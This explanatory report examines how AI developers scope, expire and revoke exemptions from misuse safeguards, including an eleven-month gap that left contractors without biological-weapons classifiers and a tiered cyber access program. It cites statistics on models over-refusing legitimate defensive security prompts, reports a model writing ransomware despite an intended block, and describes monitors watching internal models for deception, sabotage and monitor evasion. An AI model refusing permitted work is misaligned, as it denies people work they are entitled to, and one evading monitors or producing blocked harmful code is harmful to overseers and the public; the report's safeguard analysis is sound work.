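# Scoping, Expiry and Revocation of Trusted Access to Unrestricted AI Models

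## How an exemption from AI misuse safeguards is granted, limited and ended

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), add safeguards that make it harder to use the models to break into computers or produce weapons. The safeguards also stop some people whose work is lawful and useful, such as penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and scientists who study dangerous viruses. Developers make exceptions for some of them. An exemption, or grant, lets a named holder use a model with specified safeguards reduced or removed. A trusted-access program is a developer's procedure for vetting applicants and issuing grants. Most grants leave some safeguards in place.

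Four groups hold exemptions: a developer's own staff, contractors, customers and outside evaluators. Staff and contractors use models without the usual blocks to build and test the safeguards. Customers apply because the blocks interfere with their business. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, so they need to see what a model can do without safeguards. In its October 2024 plan for tiered access, Anthropic used safety testing as its example of a case in which the standard safeguards might have to be relaxed. It proposed to judge each partner on general trustworthiness and on whether the intended use was beneficial.

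### Why the same block stops attackers and researchers

In biology and computer security, dangerous and useful requests often look alike, and specialists call such work dual-use. A company that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives both examples and explains why Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users, but its assessments showed that the model could give a weapon-maker help available nowhere else. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell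 by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

Computer security has the same difficulty. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The request may come from the owner's security team or from an intruder beginning a breach.

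Users cannot settle the matter by explaining who they are. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, although all of them served a legitimate purpose. Prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the others. Rewording these prompts to remove the mention lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models are old and the count includes vague or deflecting answers, so these numbers are a poor guide to refusal rates today. The likely cause still applies, because attackers also claim to be security researchers and a model that sees only the text of a conversation cannot check.

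In a trusted-access program, the developer vets a person or organisation before any conversation with the model and ties the result to an account. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives an early outline of this arrangement for cyber work, with filters for most users, authenticated access for a trusted few, and monitoring of those few in case someone steals their credentials. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares the vetting with the know-your-customer checks that governments require of banks.

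### Classifier blocks and model refusals

Two different mechanisms can stop a request, and a grant may change one and leave the other alone.

A misuse classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic builds one by first sorting uses into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but come close to the threat. It then generates artificial requests and answers based on these groups and trains the classifier to block the harmful exchanges and allow the permitted ones. Such classifiers always block some legitimate requests. On Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web search results,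 so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

A model refusal comes from the AI model itself, which is trained to decline certain kinds of work and replies with an apology, a warning or a vague answer. The classifier is a separate model, so switching it off does not remove these refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes model refusals and classifiers as separate layers of defence. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives trusted access for security work, warns approved users that they may still meet "some model refusals and classifier blocks" on work that the program allows.

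Depending on the program, a grant may change the classifier's actions or the model's own refusals. The exemptions that Anthropic described in May 2025 applied to classifier actions. OpenAI has also changed refusals, by giving vetted users a different model. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported that the company trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its standard model, to be more permissive about security work. An approval that lifts only the classifier will not help a researcher whose request the model itself still declines.

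### Six limits on a grant

The scope of a grant is the set of limits on it. Developers need limits because vetting can fail. Anthropic listed two ways in which an attacker could exploit an exemption: by winning approval as a trusted customer, or by stealing the credentials of someone who already has it. The narrower the grant, the less either attacker gains. There are six kinds of limit:

- Domain, the subject in which the safeguards relax. A holder in Anthropic's cyber program still meets the full biology safeguards.
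- Task, the work that the holder may do. Under the terms of OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may use the access only for the research activities in its approved application.
- Model. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its specialised security models, only to customers who already hold approval for it.
- People. A company in the middle tier of Anthropic's cyber program may enrol up to 75 users, all from the team that it named when it applied.
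- Account or workspace, a workspace being a subdivision of a customer's account. An approval email that Anthropic sent to a customer in September 2026, headed *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, covered one organisation ID and no other.
- Time. The nearest published example concerns a different permission, staff access to model weights (the files that make up a model): Anthropic planned in 2024 to make it temporary, and to require a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

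Software can enforce most of these limits. A developer can leave the biology classifier running, refuse calls to a model outside the grant, or reject a request from the wrong workspace. The task limit is harder to enforce because, once the cyber classifier is off, the system cannot reliably determine whether the server under attack belongs to the researcher's employer or to a stranger. OpenAI therefore makes users of Daybreak, its cyber program, responsible for staying within the approved scope, according to the program's help page. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what members of its cyber program do so it can look for misuse afterwards.

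### Standing or task-bound, eligible or active

A standing grant stays in force until someone ends it. A task-bound grant covers one stated piece of work and ends with that work or on a set date. If nobody remembers to end a standing grant, access stays open after it is no longer needed. A task-bound grant can shut out a researcher in the middle of a project if nobody remembers to extend it.

Eligibility means approval to use reduced safeguards, and activation means turning them on for a given request or session. New holders often confuse the two. OpenAI tells Daybreak users that "approval alone does not turn on reduced refusals". The program must also be enabled for the request. On most products covered by Anthropic's cyber program, an administrator at the customer must assign access to a workspace or role before anyone can use it. On Anthropic's plans for individuals and small teams, access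 turns on automatically, and on a team plan it applies to every user.

A grant can combine the two distinctions. A security team might have standing eligibility but switch on the reduced safeguards only for the hours it needs them. When a session ends, the team remains eligible and can start another the next day without a new application.

### How a grant ends

A grant expires when it ends on a date fixed in advance, without a new decision. A credential can expire while the grant continues. For example, security teams in the entry tier of Anthropic's cyber program who use API keys (the passwords that software uses to access the model) must use keys that expire within seven days. When a key expires, the team issues another under the same approval.

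A grant can also end because the holder fails re-vetting, which checks again, at intervals or after some change, whether the holder still qualifies. OpenAI's biology terms allow it to demand further documents before it lets access continue. They also require the customer to report any material change to the information in its application, and failing to do so is a breach of contract. Without that duty, a developer might not learn of a change until the next check.

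Revocation is a decision to end a grant early, most obviously for misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber program if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving outside customers without separate approval is also grounds for removal. Suspension pauses a grant and may be lifted, which suits a developer that suspects misuse but has not yet investigated. The technical step can be the same in both cases. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on for holders who misused an exemption or went beyond its scope.

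Offboarding removes a person's access when they leave an organisation or change role. When an organisation holds the grant, it is responsible for much of this work, because its administrator decided who could use the access and the developer may never hear that someone has left. OpenAI asks its biology customers to confirm that they have relevant controls, including periodic access reviews and a named person who oversees use of the program.

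A holder can lose access without doing anything wrong, by no longer meeting an eligibility condition. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will require even the entry tier of its cyber program to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, a login method that a fake website cannot capture. In its developer console, a workspace that falls short of the program's requirements stays inactive until it meets them. If a company enrols more people than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. Holders can usually reverse such losses, often without reapplying.

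A grant that covers one model ends when the developer retires it. OpenAI will remove the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told users to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. Their existing approval will not cover every successor, since GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

### One researcher, from application to departure

In this hypothetical example, Hanne Vik is a security researcher at a hospital chain. In January she asks a model for an exploit, code that proves an attacker could use a flaw, to test the chain's appointment software. A classifier blocks the request. The chain's account administrator applies to the developer's trusted-access program, naming a team of six and describing its work. The developer checks the chain's registration and the team's qualifications, then approves the team to use two models for cyber work on the chain's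 own systems. Approval makes the team eligible, but the administrator decides whether to activate access, so Vik's request would still be blocked. The administrator then sets up a separate workspace, turns the program on there and adds Vik, and her request goes through.

Vik makes other decisions herself. In March she asks about a toxin for a colleague in the laboratory, and the biology classifier blocks her because the grant covers only cyber work. In April the model itself declines a request that the cyber classifier has let pass. The grant does not affect the model's own refusals, so she rewords the request and tries again. In May a friend at another clinic asks her to test its network. No software would stop her, because the model has no way to verify whose network it is. The task limit depends on her keeping her word, and she turns the friend down.

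In September the developer notices a burst of requests at night from an unfamiliar address and suspends the workspace. It learns that Vik was working from a conference abroad and restores access the next day. If the key had been stolen, the chain would have had to cancel it before the developer restored access. If Vik had been attacking other people's systems, the developer would have had reason to revoke the whole team's grant.

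The following January the developer re-vets the hospital chain, which passes. Vik resigns in February. The chain keeps its grant, but her access under it should end, so the administrator has to remove her from the workspace and cancel any keys she created. If the administrator forgets, she could keep using reduced safeguards under a grant the developer believes covers hospital staff, and a standing grant has no expiry date to end her access. A task-bound grant for the appointment software would have ended when that project finished, months before she left. Her new employer has to apply for its own grant, since the eligibility she used belonged to the hospital chain.

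## Anthropic's contractors without biological-weapons classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026

An exemption can also arise without an application, an approval or a named holder. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models without the misuse classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and apparently nobody at the company had decided to exempt them. They worked on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to a model and rate its answers to help improve it.

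Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) both repeat the report's main figures. Over eleven months, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had around 133 million exchanges with the models, an average of about 2,660 each. Both articles rely on the report, so they don't independently confirm Anthropic's count.

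### How one setting removed both the block and the record

Anthropic first used biological-weapons classifiers on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It said at the launch that they covered only biological weapons. When a customer sends a dangerous request, the classifier blocks the exchange and the system keeps a record for later review. Even when every block succeeds, reviewers can use these records to spot an account that keeps asking about the same pathogen.

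Anthropic's systems also had a flag, a software setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking traffic and stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Developers need a setting like this to test their classifiers, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic meant it for internal use only. However, traffic from the human-feedback platforms went through with the flag on. In Anthropic's words, this traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". To find a dangerous exchange, someone would have had to search the raw transcripts, and for most of the eleven months nobody had a reason to.

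The exemption applied to everyone on the platforms, whether or not their work involved biology. It made little difference for some contractors, who only rated a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

The exemption was attached to traffic rather than to individuals, so domain was the only usual limit on a grant that applied. Anyone hired as a contractor qualified. The flag let through any request on the platform, whether or not it was part of the contractor's assigned work. No individual held the exemption, so there was no approval date from which to count and no deadline to prompt a review. The domain stayed narrow only because the classifiers covered so little. Neither article mentions a change to the models' own refusals, so the models may still have declined some dangerous requests.

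Revocation could not make up for the missing limits. A developer revokes access when something looks wrong, and the flag had removed the signal that would have alerted Anthropic. Its reviewers could not have distinguished a contractor who spent weeks asking about pathogens from one who asked about harmless topics.

Tests from 2025 give some idea of how much work the flag saved a would-be attacker. In a public challenge that Anthropic described that May, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers, built for chemical weapons, on a first question. Only four got through all eight questions, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more, and a contractor could skip that work. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that it would regard any period when its output classifiers were down as worse than one in which attackers had a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets round the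 safeguards), though it expected such outages to be rare. The comparison fits the contractors imperfectly, because only people a vendor had hired could reach the platforms.

### The exemption Anthropic had designed

In the month the gap opened, Anthropic published its rules for deliberately exempting some organisations from the same classifiers. Organisations were eligible if the classifiers obstructed their legitimate business and they already had a relationship with the company. Anthropic manually checked whether each one was genuine, had kept to the usage policy and had basic information security. Those that passed could receive "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". Anthropic monitored how they used the access and paid outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, and in particular for markets selling the keys of exempt organisations.

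| | Vetted organisations | Feedback-platform contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Who vetted them | Anthropic, by hand | Outside vendors |
| Ground for access | A legitimate need that the classifiers blocked | A job on the platform |
| What was off | Certain classifier actions | All blocking by these classifiers |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks on use | No record of dangerous exchanges |
| How it could end | Anthropic turns the classifiers back on | No procedure; it stopped in April 2026 |

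Anthropic stated no expiry date for the vetted organisations' access and no interval for re-vetting them. It promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, but that review covers the whole system and might not catch one customer whose business or security had changed. On the published description, this too was a standing grant. The executive summary of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists evolving the access controls for exemptions as future work.

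For the vetted exemption, the policy then in force, as Anthropic quoted it in 2025, let the company share a model with reduced safeguards only if other controls gave equivalent assurance. These controls could include user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response. The contractors' exemption would have failed this standard on vetting and monitoring alone. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", a term Clubic explains as low-level malicious actors. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired at one of its vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weak points, would have been enough to get access without the classifiers.

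### Why it lasted and how it ended

In May 2025 Anthropic committed to a check that might have caught the problem. It would list its deployed models "across different surfaces" and ask whether the classifiers, access controls and monitoring still worked on each. The check seems to have left out the feedback platforms. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It now concedes that this assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

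The wording of the company's policy may explain part of the omission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, recommends that developers show that neither "product surfaces" nor stolen model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A contractor asking for help on a feedback platform uses neither, so someone who assessed the risk through those two routes could overlook the platforms.

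According to Clubic, Anthropic says it found the gap after publishing the February report. The exemption ended in April. Neither article explains what led Anthropic to the flag or what it changed, so it is unclear whether engineers removed the flag from the platforms, rewrote it or restored the records some other way. The April date in the footnote about hiring suggests the company also tightened its vendors' screening, or the access that came with the job, at about the same time.

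In April, Anthropic also received an outside tip about a different failure on the same platforms. A flaw had let a handful of people employed by data-labelling vendors obtain an API key, which they used to access models unrelated to their work. The access remained open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was running with no blocking biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

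Anthropic could therefore withdraw access quickly once it knew about a problem. The tip mattered because the company's own monitoring, including its watch for leaked keys, had apparently not caught the contractors first. Neither article connects the tip to the discovery of the flag, though Anthropic could plausibly have found the flag by searching the platforms after the first problem.

### What the surviving transcripts can show

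The flag prevented the classifiers' findings from being saved, but Anthropic still had the conversations. It ran its Claude Sonnet 5 model over every turn that a person had sent during the affected period to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

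Finding only 62 suspicious transcripts outside red-teaming is decent evidence against widespread misuse, because large numbers of the fifty thousand people exploiting the gap would have left more. The capabilities of the earlier models are also somewhat reassuring. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had not established that it needed the classifiers and had added them as a precaution.

The scan is weaker evidence that nobody misused the access, and one bad actor would be enough to cause harm. The strength of this evidence depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and neither article gives an error rate. The scan covered what people typed. If it did not also cover the model's answers, it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous reply. The original classifiers might have caught such a reply because they also screened answers.

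The red-teaming transcripts are the obvious place for an attacker to hide, since red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. According to Anthropic's footnote, a red-teaming job was also a plausible way for an attacker to gain access. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. Even if they judged all 30 correctly, the group could still have contained up to about 34 harmful transcripts at the 95% confidence level, though there may well have been none. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people a few days and given a much more reliable answer than a sample could.

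The point about short conversations rests on Anthropic's 2025 assumption that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model's help. Conversation length is also a poor measure of a person's total use. Contractors averaged 2,660 exchanges each, so one could easily have spread dozens of questions over as many short conversations. Finding that pattern would require grouping transcripts by person, and neither article mentions a search that did so.

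No outside reviewer has publicly tested the conclusion either, so the weapons chapter, with its 62 transcripts, is supported only by Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, can demand an external review of the report, but The Next Web noted in August that it had not done so. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, did review part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the chapter on models acting against their developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic also had an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 compare the same chapter with internal records.

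Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". That caution seems right, because the flag was discovered only after eleven months and routine monitoring tends to miss a setting that turns off its own records.

### Exemptions for Anthropic's own staff

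The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's teams are the clearest public sign that employees work with the biological classifiers off. Many of these conversations were probably legitimate tests of the safeguards. But neither article reports that anyone read them by hand, although more than three-fifths of everything Sonnet 5 flagged came from staff. Neither article describes a rule about which employees may use the internal flag, for what purpose or for how long. Anthropic's 2024 plan for staff access to model weights did cover purpose and duration.

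More is public about how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, quotes the August report's description of automated monitors that review samples of internal traffic after the fact. Within the most common coding tools, one monitor covers a quarter of the exchanges in which the model might take an action with real consequences. Others sample different parts of the traffic, at rates as low as 0.02% for the broadest sample. Staff then read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

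These monitors look for misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the assigned task, weakening Anthropic's security or evading the monitors themselves. A model that cooperated with an employee's request for help with a pathogen would be doing none of these things. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of this monitoring, though it logs most of it, so a biology conversation could be logged without anyone reading it. That is still better than the contractors' position, because someone can ask questions about a logged conversation later.

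The August report also has an entry on what thezvi lists as "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal work by frontier agents, and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address the sort of error that exempted the contractors, in which a setting meant for one group spreads to another without anyone deciding that it should. But they are aimed at agents, and probably wouldn't cover an employee's ordinary conversation about biology.

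Deliberate misuse by employees is a harder problem. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate research ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest access gain no significant help towards a catastrophe, which it says means taking account of internal tools that are less restricted than products. This is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow such advice alone. Once its own models can automate research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by both people and models.

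### Biology access in 2026

Since the gap closed, Anthropic has narrowed the classifier on Claude Fable 5, which now lets through most of the biology questions it used to divert. The most sensitive subjects remain closed, so a virologist or toxicologist still gets the weaker model. General users now have much less reason to seek an exemption. The remaining applicants are a smaller and more specialised group, which should make vetting by hand more practical.

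Anthropic has published little about how those specialists get access, and a good deal more about access for security work, including separate tiers. The February policy commits the company to keeping access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers at least as strong as those of 2025. The 2025 documents set out the criteria for an organisation, but not the number of holders or the length of a grant. A virology laboratory could learn from them that it can apply, but not whether its access would last through a three-year project.

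OpenAI's biology terms are more specific. They tie access to an approved application and require customers to report changes, two requirements that the contractors' exemption lacked. But OpenAI relies on customers to manage their own people, much as Anthropic relied on its vendors to screen theirs, and a customer's assurance that it has the right controls is worth little if nobody checks it.

Mistakes are also becoming more dangerous. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors make novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it thought its models might give relevant actors significant help. It had meanwhile changed the threshold for stronger protections, so that a model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise rather than just "significantly help". Anthropic says its models do not meet the new definition. thezvi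 accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about excluding other routes to a weapon. Whichever definition is better, a flag left on by accident would give access to more dangerous help now than in May 2025, when the classifiers on Opus 4 were still a precaution.

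## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has published much of the detail for security work that it leaves out for biology, including who may apply for a grant, how many people may use it and how long their API keys may last. Most of these rules are new. Until 6 October 2026, the company's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access, so a company that studied malware found on its own laptops got the same kind of grant as a firm that banks hired to test their security by breaking into their systems.

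### From one level to three

Anthropic announced the program in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026). In April 2026 the company judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Instead, eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to secure critical software. Anthropic also planned new cyber safeguards for an upcoming Opus model. According to the footnote, security professionals whose legitimate work these safeguards hindered would be able to apply to a verification program.

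Some applicants needed access quickly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of git, a program that tracks changes to code. He got an error message with a link to the application form. Anthropic approved him a few days later.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two groups of cyber requests that the company blocked at that stage. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have almost no defensive purpose, and approval did not lift the blocks on them. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools, have legitimate purposes, and approval lifted the blocks on the whole group.

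The two programs ran side by side for six months. Glasswing members had the Mythos models, which a June order suspended for a time, and members of the verification program had Opus and Sonnet. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), Anthropic announced that it would add Mythos to the verification program. It argued that access is riskiest when a user can prompt the model directly, and much less risky when the user receives only a finished patch or a security alert. This argument explains much about Anthropic's current rules for client work.

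On 6 October Anthropic merged the programs. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three tiers, which differ in how many cyber blocks Anthropic removes. Every tier includes the company's most capable models (Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and their successors.

Existing members did not have to reapply. Anthropic will evaluate them automatically for the new models and leave their settings on earlier models unchanged, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). An organisation that joined in the spring may therefore have both access to a model such as Opus 4.7 on its original terms and access to Opus 5.5 under one of that model's tiers.

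### What each tier allows

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Defense work plus authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems; research into the most severe techniques |
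| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Seat limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor authentication and seven-day API keys; from 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant authentication and no API keys | Phishing-resistant authentication, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks and limits on API keys | All the Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
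| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in about two business days, which was the old program's target. Red Team reviews are taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand. Applicants for either upper tier who qualify for a lower one get it while they wait, so a penetration-testing team can start defensive work within days. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

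Anthropic also measured how each tier affects attacks by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without a grant, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the Defense settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the Red Team settings, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate without safeguards, the condition representing Specialized Access. Fifty attempts cannot produce that percentage, so it presumably comes from a separate run.

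This evidence suggests that software safeguards are the main barrier keeping Defense users from carrying out full attacks. The test found no real difference between Red Team Access, the middle tier, and no safeguards, so once a company reaches that tier, the protection against ordinary intrusions comes from vetting, the seat limit and later monitoring. The test also measures only how often the safeguards stop an attack, not how often they interrupt a Defense user who is just taking malware apart.

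### The US government and Specialized Access

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. An applicant must show that it is authorised to carry out test attacks on systems such as power grids, and list the activities it cannot complete with Red Team Access. Running such a system is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only the Defense tier.

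Anthropic has not said which agency takes part, what the agency checks or whether it can veto an applicant. It does publish the factors it weighs across the program, several of which concern governments. An early October version of its help page listed the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over access, and the risk of diversion where an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

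Glasswing predates the tiers, and its members go straight into this one, which has the fewest blocks. They need no new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic has a practical reason not to interrupt their work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic thinks the true impact was at least five times higher. Both figures are based on Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and ETV Bharat notes that the partners classified their findings in different ways.

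### What holds each limit in place

A grant in any tier changes only the cyber safeguards, and some acts remain prohibited in all three, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), extortion and physical damage. The tiers differ in which prohibited acts the safeguards also block. In Red Team Access, Help Net Security reports, real-time blocks still cover acts that could cause physical harm or wide disruption, such as deploying ransomware. If Specialized Access has no safeguards in practice, as in Anthropic's test, the prohibitions in that tier depend on the customer keeping its promise and on Anthropic noticing violations afterwards.

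Approval covers a single organisation. A company's accounts for the Claude apps and the developer console count as separate organisations, so a company that wants reduced safeguards in both has to apply twice.

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how an administrator turns on the grant. The administrator picks or creates a workspace, adds the approved users, attaches the grant and checks a panel that flags unmet security conditions. Anthropic does not allow the cyber grant in the default workspace, which stops a company from switching it on for all its traffic by accident. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator attaches the grant to a custom role instead. Once a workspace is active, the grant applies to every request in that workspace, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak has a switch on each request. Anthropic limits Team plans, which cannot divide their users,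 to the Defense tier.

Every administrator of an organisation takes a seat, so a company can exceed its seat limit, and lose access in every workspace, without adding a tester. Suppose a company with Specialized Access has five administrators and twenty testers, which fills its 25 seats. If it then makes someone in accounts an administrator to handle invoices, all twenty testers lose access, perhaps in the middle of a test. A sudden outage makes it hard for a grant to spread unnoticed, but it also cuts off people who had no part in the mistake.

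In both upper tiers, only people from the team named in the application may have access. An in-house red team, which imitates attackers against its own employer, gives Anthropic its name, its leader and an approximate headcount, but no list of members. Anthropic could therefore hardly tell whether a newly added person belongs to the team. The employer has to apply this limit itself, just as it handles the background checks that Anthropic asks it to attest to.

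### Work for clients

Every tier covers security work on the holder's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for clients needs a separate approval for each service or product that the holder sells. Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

- In a managed service, the holder's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for this and aims to answer in about a week.
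- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can, for example, prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications.

The order follows the company's argument in August that danger rises with direct access to the model. It also means that a penetration-testing firm, one of the main intended users of Red Team Access, cannot immediately use its new access on a client's network. The firm first needs approval for the service, and the two reviews could take about three weeks if Anthropic meets its targets. A firm that serves clients before that approval risks removal.

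The approval covers the whole service, so a firm does not apply again for each client or test. The closest condition to a per-task limit applies to in-house and government red teams, which must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks for that confirmation once, at application, and does not describe any check on individual tests.

### The use-case limit in an approval email

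Under the old single level, Anthropic tied each grant to the work the applicant had described. In the September approval email, Anthropic said it had adjusted the safeguards for "the cyber use cases you described" and could revoke or narrow the change if the activity went beyond them. According to the same email, it had stopped blocking dual-use security work by default on the account, including basic penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty hunting. Nothing in the email suggests that this setting was tailored to the applicant's description. A customer who had asked for help with bug bounties could apparently have moved on to penetration testing without meeting a new block, though Anthropic could then have ended the grant.

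The email also stated that ransomware, bulk data theft and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers an attacker uses to control compromised machines) would stay blocked whatever the customer's status. Helton had seen a similar caveat in April, but reported that Claude Opus 4.7 still wrote ransomware for him after he was approved.

Helton's account is a single report from the program's first weeks, about a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and he does not say whether the code would have worked. It still matters for the use-case limit, because if a block that Anthropic meant to be absolute could fail, a limit with no apparent block behind it depends even more on someone reading the records. Helton also thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic has since tightened it. Individual applicants now show a physical identity document and may have to take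 a live selfie, and companies give their registration number.

The October tiers use software to enforce part of the use-case limit, blocking Defense users from offensive work that the old grant would have let through. In September the list of prohibited uses included command-and-control servers, but Anthropic's October examples do not. Red teams often need such servers to imitate an intruder, so Anthropic may have moved them into the Red Team tier, but its list is not exhaustive and an applicant would have to ask.

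Otherwise, Anthropic relies on its records of members' use, with one exception. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may use their cyber grant on their own systems with zero data retention, so Anthropic does not store their requests and answers. This combines reduced blocks with no stored conversations, a milder version of the combination that hid the contractors' exemption. Anthropic has vetted these organisations, however, and some real-time blocks remain in the two lower tiers. This autumn it expects to offer a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible companies would keep the records in cloud storage that they control.

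### How access ends

In the early October version of its help page, Anthropic said that it might "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". In the version dated 6 October, it added the condition that it must see activity that breaks its policies, but kept the decision at its sole discretion.

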